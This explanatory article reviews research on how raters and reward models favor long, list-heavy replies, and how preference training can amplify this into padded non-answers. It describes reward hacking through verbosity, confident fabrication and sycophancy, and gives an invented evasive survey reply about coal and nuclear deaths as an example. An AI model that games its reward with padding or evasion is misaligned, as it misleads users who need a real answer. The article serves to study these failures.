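# How length and coverage biases in reward models can favor padded non-answers

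## What is a padded non-answer, and how does preference training score one?

A padded non-answer is a reply that looks responsive and covers a lot of material but does not give the requested answer, even though one was available. Here the term applies to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict text, then to follow instructions. In the next stage, preference training, developers tune them towards replies that people, or other models standing in for people, judge to be better. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists answers made uninformative by repetition and hedging among the common signs that developers of early chat models had overdone this training.

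Judges often prefer long replies that look comprehensive, and this preference is one suspected cause of padded non-answers. If it is strong enough, a reply that lists considerations without reaching a decision could outscore a short correct answer, and training would then make such replies more common.

### One question, three replies

One example is the question of whether nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity than coal. Coal kills far more, though people argue about it, largely because of the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. According to Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Nuclear power supplying the same amount every year would cause one death every 33 years.

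The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, spread over the 96,876 terawatt-hours that nuclear plants generated between 1965 and 2021. Those tolls are open to dispute, but nuclear power would have to have killed about 2.4 million people in that period, some 870 times the assumed number, to match coal's death rate. The coal figure is probably too low because it reflects European plants with strict pollution controls. It comes from a 2007 paper by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, according to Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020). The true global average could be four to nine times higher.

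A chat assistant might reply to the question in any of three ways (all three are invented). It might answer directly:

> No. Coal kills far more people, about 25 per terawatt-hour against roughly 0.03 for nuclear, and the nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima.

It might openly decline:

> I don't take positions on how nuclear power and coal compare, so I won't answer this one.

Or it might write a survey:

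> The safety of energy sources is a complex and important topic, and there are several factors to consider.
>
> - Accidents: Nuclear power has had serious accidents, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, and estimates of the death tolls vary.
> - Air pollution: Burning coal releases pollutants that can harm the health of people who live nearby.
> - Mining: Both coal and uranium come from mines, and mining carries risks for workers.
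> - Climate: Coal emits large amounts of carbon dioxide, while nuclear plants emit very little.
> - Data: Figures differ with the region, the period and the method of counting.
>
> Each source has its own risks and benefits, and a fair comparison depends on which of these factors you weigh most heavily.

The survey is about five times as long as the direct answer, and almost all of it is true. Only the last sentence is misleading, because the question already specified deaths per unit of electricity, so the answer doesn't depend on the user's weights. Our World in Data discusses the same points but also explains how much each one matters. Gaps in the accident records are unlikely to change the ranking much, and counting toxic exposure across supply chains would widen coal's disadvantage. The survey omits these judgments, so a user who wanted to know which source is deadlier still does not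 know.

The refusal gives no answer either, but the user can see that and ask elsewhere. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2026 makes a similar distinction. It treats giving "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people" as a breach of honesty, but allows Claude to keep its opinions to itself. That norm concerns motive, whereas a scoring process can produce the same reply without any motive, because similar replies scored well. The norm also allows honest surveys of views, which may be the right reply when a disputed question has no well-supported answer.

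### From a comparison to a score

Preference training starts from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two replies and a label marking which reply a rater judged better. The rater may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model used in place of a person. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human judgment at about a dollar or more, and of a model's judgment at less than a cent.

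Some rating forms let people mark how much better one reply is, but developers have often reduced that mark to a win or loss before training on it. A rater who finds the survey slightly more thorough than the direct answer then contributes the same label as one who finds it far better.

A reward model learns to predict these labels. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a whole reply into a single number, r. The standard way to fit the numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

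P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the survey scores 2.0 and the direct answer scores 1.2. The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model assigns the survey a 69% chance of being preferred. Only the gap affects this probability, so scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would give the same result.

The formula can also be used to calculate the score gap from raters' choices. If 69 raters in 100 picked the survey, the gap that fits best is ln(69/31), which is 0.8 again. A moderate lean among raters becomes a bonus in the score, but the score is a single number, so it doesn't show the reasons for that lean. The raters may have liked the survey's length or its tidy list, or some of them may distrust nuclear power and have disliked the blunt "No."

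### What training does with the gap

The language model being trained is called the policy, and developers can use such scores to steer it in several ways. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes replies that scored better than expected more likely, with a limit on how much any one update can gain. A second network predicts the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that network and instead compares each reply's score with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the pairs directly, without a separate reward model, and raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Best-of-N sampling draws N replies and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

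The three training methods normally include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

The effect of a 0.8 gap in reward depends on β, the weight on the penalty. Lambert shows that the policy that best trades reward against the penalty gives each reply its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes the survey one time in ten and the direct answer the other nine. The survey's share rises to 20% with β at 1, 86% with β at 0.2, and 99.7% with β at 0.1. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of why RLHF lengthens replies, used 0.04 in its standard runs. These percentages are not forecasts, because real training stops short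 of the ideal and reward models differ in the scale of their scores. Still, a preference that splits raters 69 to 31 can in principle yield a policy that almost never gives the direct answer.

A small bias in a reward model can have large effects. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring reply, so the size of the gap between scores doesn't matter. If one reply in ten is a survey and surveys always score higher, the top-scoring of 16 replies will be a survey 81% of the time, whether the gap is 0.8 or 0.008. GRPO is similar because it divides each reply's lead over the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If a group contains only surveys with one score and direct answers with another, shrinking the gap a hundredfold barely changes the computed advantages.

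### Length, coverage, vagueness and the missing verdict

It is tempting to call all of this verbosity and move on. Lambert, for instance, uses "chattiness" for growing length and also for heavy formatting and bulleted lists. But the survey differs from the direct answer in four separate respects. It is longer. It has more coverage, in the sense that it mentions more points, whether or not it analyzes them. It is vaguer, with general claims where the direct answer has figures. And it lacks a verdict, the sentence or sentences that commit to an answer with whatever confidence the evidence warrants. ("Probably coal, though the data are poor" is a verdict too.)

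These properties tend to turn up together, but a reply can have any one of them without the rest:

| Property | A reply with this property and none of the others |
|---|---|
| Length | Several paragraphs that work step by step through a single calculation, deaths per terawatt-hour, and end with "so coal is far deadlier" |
| Coverage | "Coal, by 25 deaths per terawatt-hour to 0.03, counting air pollution and accidents in mining, transport, construction and maintenance." |
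| Vagueness | "Coal is generally a good deal worse." |
| No verdict | "Chernobyl killed about 433 people." |

Singhal and colleagues point out that a longer reply may simply be more informative, so length is not a fault in itself. Length bias occurs when a reward model scores a longer reply higher even though the added text does not make it better. Coverage bias occurs when the model scores a reply higher for mentioning more points, whether or not they are relevant to the answer.

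Separating the four properties matters most when interpreting experiments. If raters prefer the survey to the direct answer, the result doesn't show which property caused the preference, because all four changed at once. A cleaner test would replace the survey's evasive last sentence with one of the same length that names coal as far deadlier. This adds a verdict while keeping length and coverage the same. If the new version scores higher, raters value verdicts, and the original survey beat the direct answer despite lacking one. If it scores no higher, raters aren't rewarding the verdict, so a preference for length cannot be the whole problem.

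### The suspected chain

The hypothesis linking these biases to padded non-answers is that raters tend to prefer replies that look complete, the reward model learns this preference, and training amplifies it. Under this hypothesis, training favors padded non-answers because the easiest way to make a reply look complete is to list considerations without deciding between them.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a review of how models exploit flawed scores, give a general account of the first three links. Raters find complex answers hard to evaluate, so they take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model compresses many qualities into one number, which preserves easily measured features such as length better than subtle ones such as conciseness. Optimization then favors whichever preserved feature is easiest to produce. They rightly present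 this as a hypothesis, since any link could fail. Raters might prefer longer replies only where those replies are better, or a developer might correct the reward model before training on it.

An example in Lambert shows how far the first three links can go without the fourth. It compares a Tülu 3 model's answers to the question of what RLHF is, before and after preference training. Both answer the question. The earlier answer is four paragraphs of prose. The later one has similar information but is longer, with numbered points and separate lists of applications and challenges, even though the developers had used a length-controlled form of DPO.

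The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth link, which does not follow from the other three. A policy rewarded only for length and coverage could write the entire survey and then add a one-sentence verdict without losing either. For the policy to leave the verdict out, something else must make including it risk a lower reward.

One possible reason to omit a verdict is risk, since a verdict can be wrong or displease the judge, while a list of true considerations rarely offends anyone. As an invented example, if a closing verdict adds 0.3 to the score when the judge agrees and subtracts 1.0 when the judge disagrees, leaving it out gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of agreement is below 77%. Another possible reason is that a verdict takes more knowledge. Headings such as accidents, pollution and mining fit almost any dispute about energy, but a reliable verdict on coal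 and nuclear power requires some idea of the death rates.

Training can also favor confidence over hedging. Wang and colleagues argue that when an evaluator rewards only answers that look logical, a confident fabrication scores higher than an admission of uncertainty. Lambert lists both verbose, confident-sounding replies and hedging ones among the results of over-optimization. Which kind scores higher may depend on the judge and the question. A judge that rewards confidence would mark the survey down for its last sentence, and on the coal question it would probably prefer a long reply that ends by naming coal.

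## Do people rate longer and fuller-looking answers higher?

People usually rate longer and fuller-looking answers higher, though the size of the preference depends on who is judging and what they compare. Most of the evidence comes from natural comparisons, in which people choose between two replies that differ in length and in many other ways. The longer reply may therefore win because it is better. A few experiments avoid this problem by changing the length while keeping the content fixed.

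### How often the longer reply wins

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, calculated how often people preferred the longer of two answers in three collections of long-form answers. The collections were their own, one from an academic study called HURDLES, and one from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using web searches.

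| Answers compared | Judges | Pairs | Longer answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' own collection | Experts in the subject | 129 | 68% |
| WebGPT, human against model | Non-experts | 637 | 52% |
| WebGPT, model against model | Non-experts | 1,923 | 57% |
| HURDLES, human against model | Non-experts | 419 | 61% |
| HURDLES, model against model | Non-experts | 370 | 48% |

Chance would give 50%, so two of these five figures show almost no preference. The highest is uncertain by about eight points either way, and the history questions may have raised it. On those questions, the human-written answers were much longer than the model's, and the historians chose the human answer about three-quarters of the time.

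Users of chat assistants prefer longer replies more strongly when the gap in length is very large. Scale AI, which sells training data, asks users of its chat application to compare two replies mid-conversation, and they can call a tie. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a reply won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The preference is weaker when the gap is smaller. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual replies of up to 300 words, found only a slight human bias towards the longer one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the preference as modest in HH-RLHF, a set of preference pairs that Anthropic released.

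These shares also mix up length with the model that wrote the reply. If stronger models write more, longer replies will win even if nobody cares about length. Analysts deal with this by adding a term for length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in length)

Here γ measures how much length matters after accounting for which models are competing. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang fitted a version of this formula to votes from a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. They also included counts of headers, lists and bold text, and found that length mattered most.

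A newer analysis found a smaller role for length. It used votes from compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government that had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 of the site's French-language votes, controlling for the model, formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure. An increase of one standard deviation in the length difference was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 52%. Bold text (11%) and varied vocabulary (16.8%) had stronger associations, while lists had no clear association of their own. But long replies also tend to contain more bold text and lists, so the analysis has to divide a shared effect among these features, and the estimate for each depends on what else is included.

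### What predicts preference besides length

A reply can look full without being especially long, and people also seem to prefer more complete answers. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long-form answers in *LFQA-HP-1M*. They scored about 5,000 of these pairs on nine qualities, mostly with automatic tools, and fitted a regression to predict the winner from those scores. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Conciseness also had a positive weight (0.17), so people in this sample seem to have liked answers that covered the question without wasting words.

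Factuality had a weight of only 0.05, which could mean that people barely noticed errors or that the software was bad at finding them. About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset treats an answer as preferred if it was posted later than another and still scored higher. Those labels reflect what a community upvoted, not how a paid rater judged two replies side by side.

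### Length often carries information

As Singhal and colleagues noted, a longer answer may win because it is more informative. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a paper about removing length bias, acknowledges that people typically rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. If so, the correlation between length and preference is partly justified, and a reward model without it would underrate thorough answers.

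The French votes fit this account fairly well. Among answers shorter than the median, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. Among longer answers, the increase in odds was 6.3%. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if readers usually learn something from the first few hundred words and less from later ones. But a simple preference for length could also weaken as answers get longer.

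Zilinskas and colleagues also checked more directly whether voters' taste for long, heavily formatted replies is only a bias. If it is, removing its influence should bring the ranking of models closer to their results on independent tests. Across 38 models, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.64 after the full set of controls. The uncertainty is large enough that the drop may not be real, but there is no sign of the improvement expected from removing a bias. The check is still indirect, since a capable model can write a padded reply.

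Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judgments mainly through the amount of information in a reply. A reply pasted three times in a row did worse than the original. But their judge was GPT-4, so this is weak evidence of how people rate answers.

### The same content in more words

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) separated the effect of length from that of information in a randomized trial with ten reviews of scientific papers. Evaluators scored either the original short version of a review or a "uselessly elongated" one, which had more words but the same underlying content. According to *WarrantScore* (2026), a later paper on automatic scoring of reviews, the experts tended to rate the elongated reviews higher, so even people who knew the field showed length bias in the strict sense. Still, ten reviews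 is a small set, and a rater who sees both versions side by side, as in a preference pair, might find the padding easier to notice.

Experiments with language models have measured trust more often than preference. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants saw a model's answers with explanations of three different lengths. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were likely to be right. The experiment also varied how certain the explanations sounded, and "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence.

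*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers with and without an explanation. Explanations made participants rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. When the model explained a wrong answer, only 17.2% of participants' own answers were correct. Participants also rated replies with explanations more highly and were less likely to ask a follow-up question, which is how a user would normally discover that a padded non-answer was missing something. But an explanation is more than padding, and these replies did give an answer. People might react differently to an explanation without an answer.

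### Counting points instead of weighing them

If raters take length as a sign of thoroughness, as Wang and colleagues suggest, they could treat the number of points the same way. A rater can see in a second or two that the survey of coal and nuclear power has five points with headings, but has to know or look up the death rates to judge the direct answer.

Psychologists were studying this shortcut by 1984, when Richard Petty and John Cacioppo compared the effects of messages containing three arguments and nine. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, report that people in that study who seemed to be relying on rules of thumb agreed more with the nine-argument messages. They add that readers often notice differences in argument quality only when they assess the content carefully.

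Whether people make that effort depends partly on how much they care. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments and either a sports celebrity or an ordinary citizen endorsing the product. The quality of the arguments had more influence on students who were highly involved with the product, while the endorser had more influence on students with low involvement. A paid rater who will never use the answer is arguably closer to the students with low involvement.

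These experiments are only an analogy, because they measured whether people came to agree with a position or like a product. A rater judges the quality of a reply, and a padded non-answer may have no position to agree with. Direct evidence of how carefully raters read is scarce. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), who describe the French site in *compar:IA*, warn that some users may vote without reading both replies carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. They can't tell how many do this, because the site has no way to observe how users read.

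The votes are weak evidence that bold text works mainly at first glance, while length keeps some of its appeal as people see more of each model. Bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. The figure for length fell from 10.9% to 7.7%, a drop that could be chance. Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

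Asking raters to spend longer may not help much. In a fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the correlation between time spent and accuracy was only 0.099. People may spend more time on harder claims, which would hide some of the benefit of extra time.

### Does expertise change the preference?

The study by Xu and colleagues, the usual reference on this question, does not show that experts are less impressed by length. They should be if points are easier to count than to weigh, because experts can weigh the points. Xu and colleagues hired 13 freelance experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice. Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from the crowd workers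 who had rated WebGPT's answers. The crowd workers could consult source documents but had no special knowledge.

Experts gave completeness as a deciding reason 12 times, and crowd workers 6 times. Experts also cited factual accuracy more often, 36 times to 20. Crowd workers more often cited conciseness and specific detail, and they preferred short, direct answers even when those might be incomplete. At best, this suggests that experts care more about completeness than crowd workers do. The counts are small, the two groups judged different questions, and the answers came from models that are now very old.

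For these experts, completeness also required more than making many points. One question was why people go bald on the top of the head but not the sides. The expert chose an answer that gave both hormonal and environmental causes over one that began "Seems unsettled but here's a theory" and gave a single explanation. The expert doubted that the single theory was fully accurate and complained that both answers left out genetics. That judgment took knowledge of the subject, but the resulting label records only the preference for the answer that named more causes and sounded less unsure.

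A much larger study of clinicians, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It collected 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians, who judged replies from 13 models. The replies they preferred were systematically longer. In 5,168 of the comparisons, the clinicians had also rated both replies in detail. For these, a formula using length, clarity and completeness predicted their choices slightly better than one using accuracy and harmlessness.

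Elhassan and colleagues call the first three "surface" features, but completeness seems to be more than that, since an answer that omits a dangerous drug interaction has a serious fault. The clinicians picked the reply they had rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time. In 39% of cases, however, the winner was no more accurate than the loser, so something else must have decided the vote. Length and apparent completeness could matter most in these cases, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

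### Few datasets record whether there was a verdict

None of this shows that people prefer a padded non-answer to a direct answer. To test that, researchers would have to mark which replies commit to an answer, and these studies generally did not. Zilinskas and colleagues measured 13 features of each reply's form, such as headers and sentence length, but a reply that ends "so coal is far deadlier" and one that ends "it depends" can match on all 13. In the peer-review trial, the padded reviews kept the content of the originals, presumably including their judgments of the papers.

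LFQA-HP-1M is a large dataset, but Jahan and colleagues filtered out questions answerable with yes or no, as well as requests for opinions and recommendations. A missing verdict is easiest to spot in answers to those questions. The filter would probably have excluded the question about coal and nuclear power.

Of the nine qualities Jahan and colleagues studied, relevance comes closest to measuring whether an answer gives a verdict. They define it as whether the answer directly addresses the question. Its weight in the regression was negative (−0.31), which would mean that people were less likely to choose an answer the more directly it addressed the question. That is hard to believe. Jahan and colleagues suggest that verbose answers scored well on relevance but lost anyway. Another possibility is that relevance overlaps so much with coherence and completeness, which language models also scored,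 that the regression could not separate their effects.

Even a preference for complete answers could either lower or raise a padded answer's rating. Jahan and colleagues define a complete answer as one that addresses everything the question asked. By that definition, the survey of coal and nuclear power is badly incomplete, and a careful rater should mark it down. But a rater who looked only at its five headings might call it the most complete of the three replies.

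## How strongly do reward models favor length, and why?

Early reward models favored length so strongly that longer replies could account for most of the reward gained in training. Several current ones favor it only weakly, and on some tasks they give long replies lower scores. Raters usually prefer length only modestly, so a strong bias in training must arise somewhere between the raters and the finished model.

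### Most of the reward came from writing more

In the founding study, from 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, human raters chose between two answers. Stack uses technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD's labels are artificial. A language model wrote both replies to each prompt, and the rejected reply is the one it wrote under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

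Replies grew longer on all three. To measure how much of the extra reward came from the added length, they sorted replies into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average score in each bin before and after training. If 110-token replies score no higher after training than before, the policy hasn't learned to write better replies of that length. If the same is true in every bin, any overall gain must come from moving replies into longer bins, which score higher. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins.

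| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Average reply before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average reply after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

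The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because replies from before and after training barely overlapped in length, leaving few bins for a direct comparison. Tripling the KL penalty kept more replies in the same length range, and the share in that run was 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its replies were already close to the maximum length before training and had little room to grow.

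The method also attributes the reward for useful content to length, so the shares measure how much the reward depended on writing more, not how much of the extra text was padding.

### A reward for length alone

The last two rows of the table come from a blunter test. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest at a target length (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD) and falls as a reply gets shorter or longer. This formula doesn't measure whether a reply is correct or even makes sense. Yet when a panel of model judges compared replies with the starting model's, they preferred those from models trained on the formula about as often as those from models trained on the learned reward.

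A preference for length among the judges can't fully explain the results of training on length alone. On WebGPT, the model trained this way wrote replies averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from the model trained on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave a higher average, 141 tokens, but won only 48% of comparisons, so training on length must have changed something besides length.

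Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty was responsible. It keeps the policy close to its usual writing, so the policy has to reach the target length by adding description instead of repeating itself. Without the penalty, the win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD, but barely changed on Stack. So pressure for length can make very short replies more informative. The result reflects worse on the learned reward models, which trained on thousands of preference pairs and did little better than a token count.

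### What the extra length contained

One WebGPT question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence that adults have developed the muscle memory to keep still. After PPO, its answer was about six times as long. It started with muscle control, then mentioned discomfort, the danger of falling, personal choice and medical conditions, and suggested medication for people who move too much. It concluded that staying in bed is "mostly a matter of choice and comfort", which does not fit well with its opening point about muscle control.

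Another question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups, which is wrong. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then wrote a long paragraph explaining, for each of the other mixtures, why a magnet would not work.

Both longer replies are padded, but both still contain a verdict, and one verdict improved. These are selected samples from a small and now very old model, so we can't infer from them how often verdicts disappeared. They do show that a policy can respond to a length bias by adding extra considerations around its answer while keeping the answer.

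### Tracing the bias to the reward model

Singhal and colleagues next tested four changes to PPO to see which parts of training caused replies to grow longer. The changes were tripling the weight of the KL penalty, leaving out replies above a length limit, adding a length penalty to the score, and rescaling the scores to steady them.

On WebGPT, the length penalty stopped the reward from rising at all. The other three changes cut the average reply from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. With two of them, the model judges rated the replies about as highly as those from standard PPO, so the extra hundred or so tokens had added very little. But in every successful run, on all three datasets, replies were still longer than the starting model's. The reward was always lower than under standard PPO, and length accounted for a similar share of the remaining gain, so the policy still had an incentive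 to write more.

The reward models' preference for longer replies was easy to find. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length across eight replies to the same prompt, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They also trained new reward models on data balanced by length, discarding pairs until the longer reply was preferred as often as the shorter one at each size of length gap.

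| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer reply was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy in predicting labels | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

WebGPT's reward model has the strongest correlation with length, even though its raters favored longer answers least. This suggests that reward models don't simply copy the length preference in their data. Balancing the WebGPT data removed the correlation but left a model that did barely better than guessing, so the original model had apparently learned little except length. On RLCD, balancing hardly affected the correlation.

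The best evidence that the reward model is the main source of the length bias comes from the Stack dataset. When Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with the balanced reward model, the average reply shrank from the starting model's 203 tokens to 148. The judges preferred these replies to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. Only the reward model's data had changed between the two PPO runs. However, this worked on only one of the three datasets.

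Reward models exaggerate a slight lean toward longer replies, apparently because length is one of the few patterns they can learn from noisy labels. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked every training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the confidence stayed near zero, meaning the model never learned to tell the better reply from the worse. In most of the pairs a model ranked confidently, the rater had preferred the longer reply. When a model was confident but disagreed with the rater, it had usually picked the longer reply.

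Singhal and colleagues reduced length bias by adding training pairs in which the rejected reply answered a different question. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell to 0.35 and accuracy rose slightly, perhaps because length doesn't help identify an irrelevant answer. Policies trained with these reward models still wrote longer replies than the starting model.

The initial preference for length comes from the labels. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that annotators are told to choose the more informative reply, which is usually longer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, call verbosity the most common way that models exploit a reward in practice, and attribute this mainly to raters' preference for longer replies. Raters may introduce a slight preference for length that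 the reward model then exaggerates.

Reward models trained on other criteria can favor shorter replies. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgments of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen replies. A short refusal is often harmless. Training without a separate reward model does not remove the length bias. DPO, which doesn't use one, lengthened WebGPT replies from 100 tokens to 164.

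### How a small bonus becomes a large effect

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ideal policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward / β) before rescaling, so a bonus for length compounds as replies get longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reward model adds 0.2 to the score for every 100 tokens, whatever they contain. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply would then beat an equally good one that is 100 tokens shorter 55% of the time. A developer could easily overlook a bias that small. But with β at 0.1, an extra 100 tokens multiplies the odds of a reply by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, an extra 200 by about 55, and an extra 300 by about 400.

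The effect on average length depends on how long the starting model's replies are. Suppose 70% of them have 100 tokens, 25% have 200 and 5% have 300. Under the ideal policy, these shares become 13%, 35% and 52%, and the average rises from 135 tokens to 238. The longest replies become the majority, even though the reward model scores them only slightly higher than the 200-token ones.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They study models that agree with users' false beliefs, but their theorem covers any bounded feature of a reply, including its length under a token limit. The ideal policy has more of the feature than the starting model if and only if the feature is positively correlated with exp(reward / β) among the starting model's replies. They conclude that optimization amplifies a bias already in the reward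 rather than creating one.

A feature can satisfy this condition without earning any reward itself. Suppose a reward model favors length and ignores whether a reply gives a verdict. If 30% of the starting model's long replies lack a verdict and only 10% of its short ones do, raising the share of long replies from 20% to 80% increases missing verdicts from 14% to 26%. Verdicts become rarer only because training favors long replies, which contain them less often. If long replies reached a verdict more often than short ones, the same training would make missing verdicts less common. Singhal and colleagues did not count verdicts, and the bed and magnet examples give no reason to expect fewer of them.

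In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared trained models' outputs with their preference data. In a summarization task, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but training doubled the length of the policy's summaries. In a set of helpfulness comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained lists, but after training, roughly half of the policy's replies did.

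The reward models' preference for lists is the more surprising result, because the labels show no such preference. The models may have picked up a feature that often accompanies lists, or they may have scored replies incorrectly when those replies were unlike their training data. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that reward models typically rely on several correlated surface features, which would fit the first explanation. Averaging the scores of five reward models didn't help, because all five made the same mistake.

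Training does not always make outputs longer, however. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy in summaries, the policy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer specific claims leaves fewer chances to be wrong.

### The bonus levels off

The effect of length on reward can vary with how long the response already is, so a fixed bonus per 100 tokens is too simple a description. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on Anthropic's HH data, then trained a small network to predict its scores from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

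The model was still heavily biased toward longer replies. It agreed with the raters on 81% of pairs when they had preferred the longer reply and on 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. A second reward model, built on Google's Gemma 2, agreed with them on only 48% of the pairs where they had preferred the shorter reply, slightly below chance.

A length-bonus curve that levels off limits the amplification. If the invented bonus in the earlier example stopped growing at 200 tokens, the average reply would rise to 189 tokens instead of 238. Most of the pressure to add length would also fall on very short replies. The 23-word direct answer about coal and nuclear power is on the steep part of the curve, while the survey is past it and would gain little from a sixth or seventh heading. A direct answer could therefore recover most of the length bonus with two or three more sentences of explanation,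 without turning into a survey.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole curve as bias to remove. That probably goes too far, because part of the early rise may reflect quality, as with the similarly shaped curve for votes on the French comparison site.

### Several newer reward models penalize length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math, where length can change while the answer stays the same. They had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words, with instructions to keep the answer.

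Each reward model had to score a correct solution above an incorrect one, once with a concise version of the correct solution and once with a verbose version. The incorrect solution was the same both times, so a reward model without length bias should succeed equally often with either version.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
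| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

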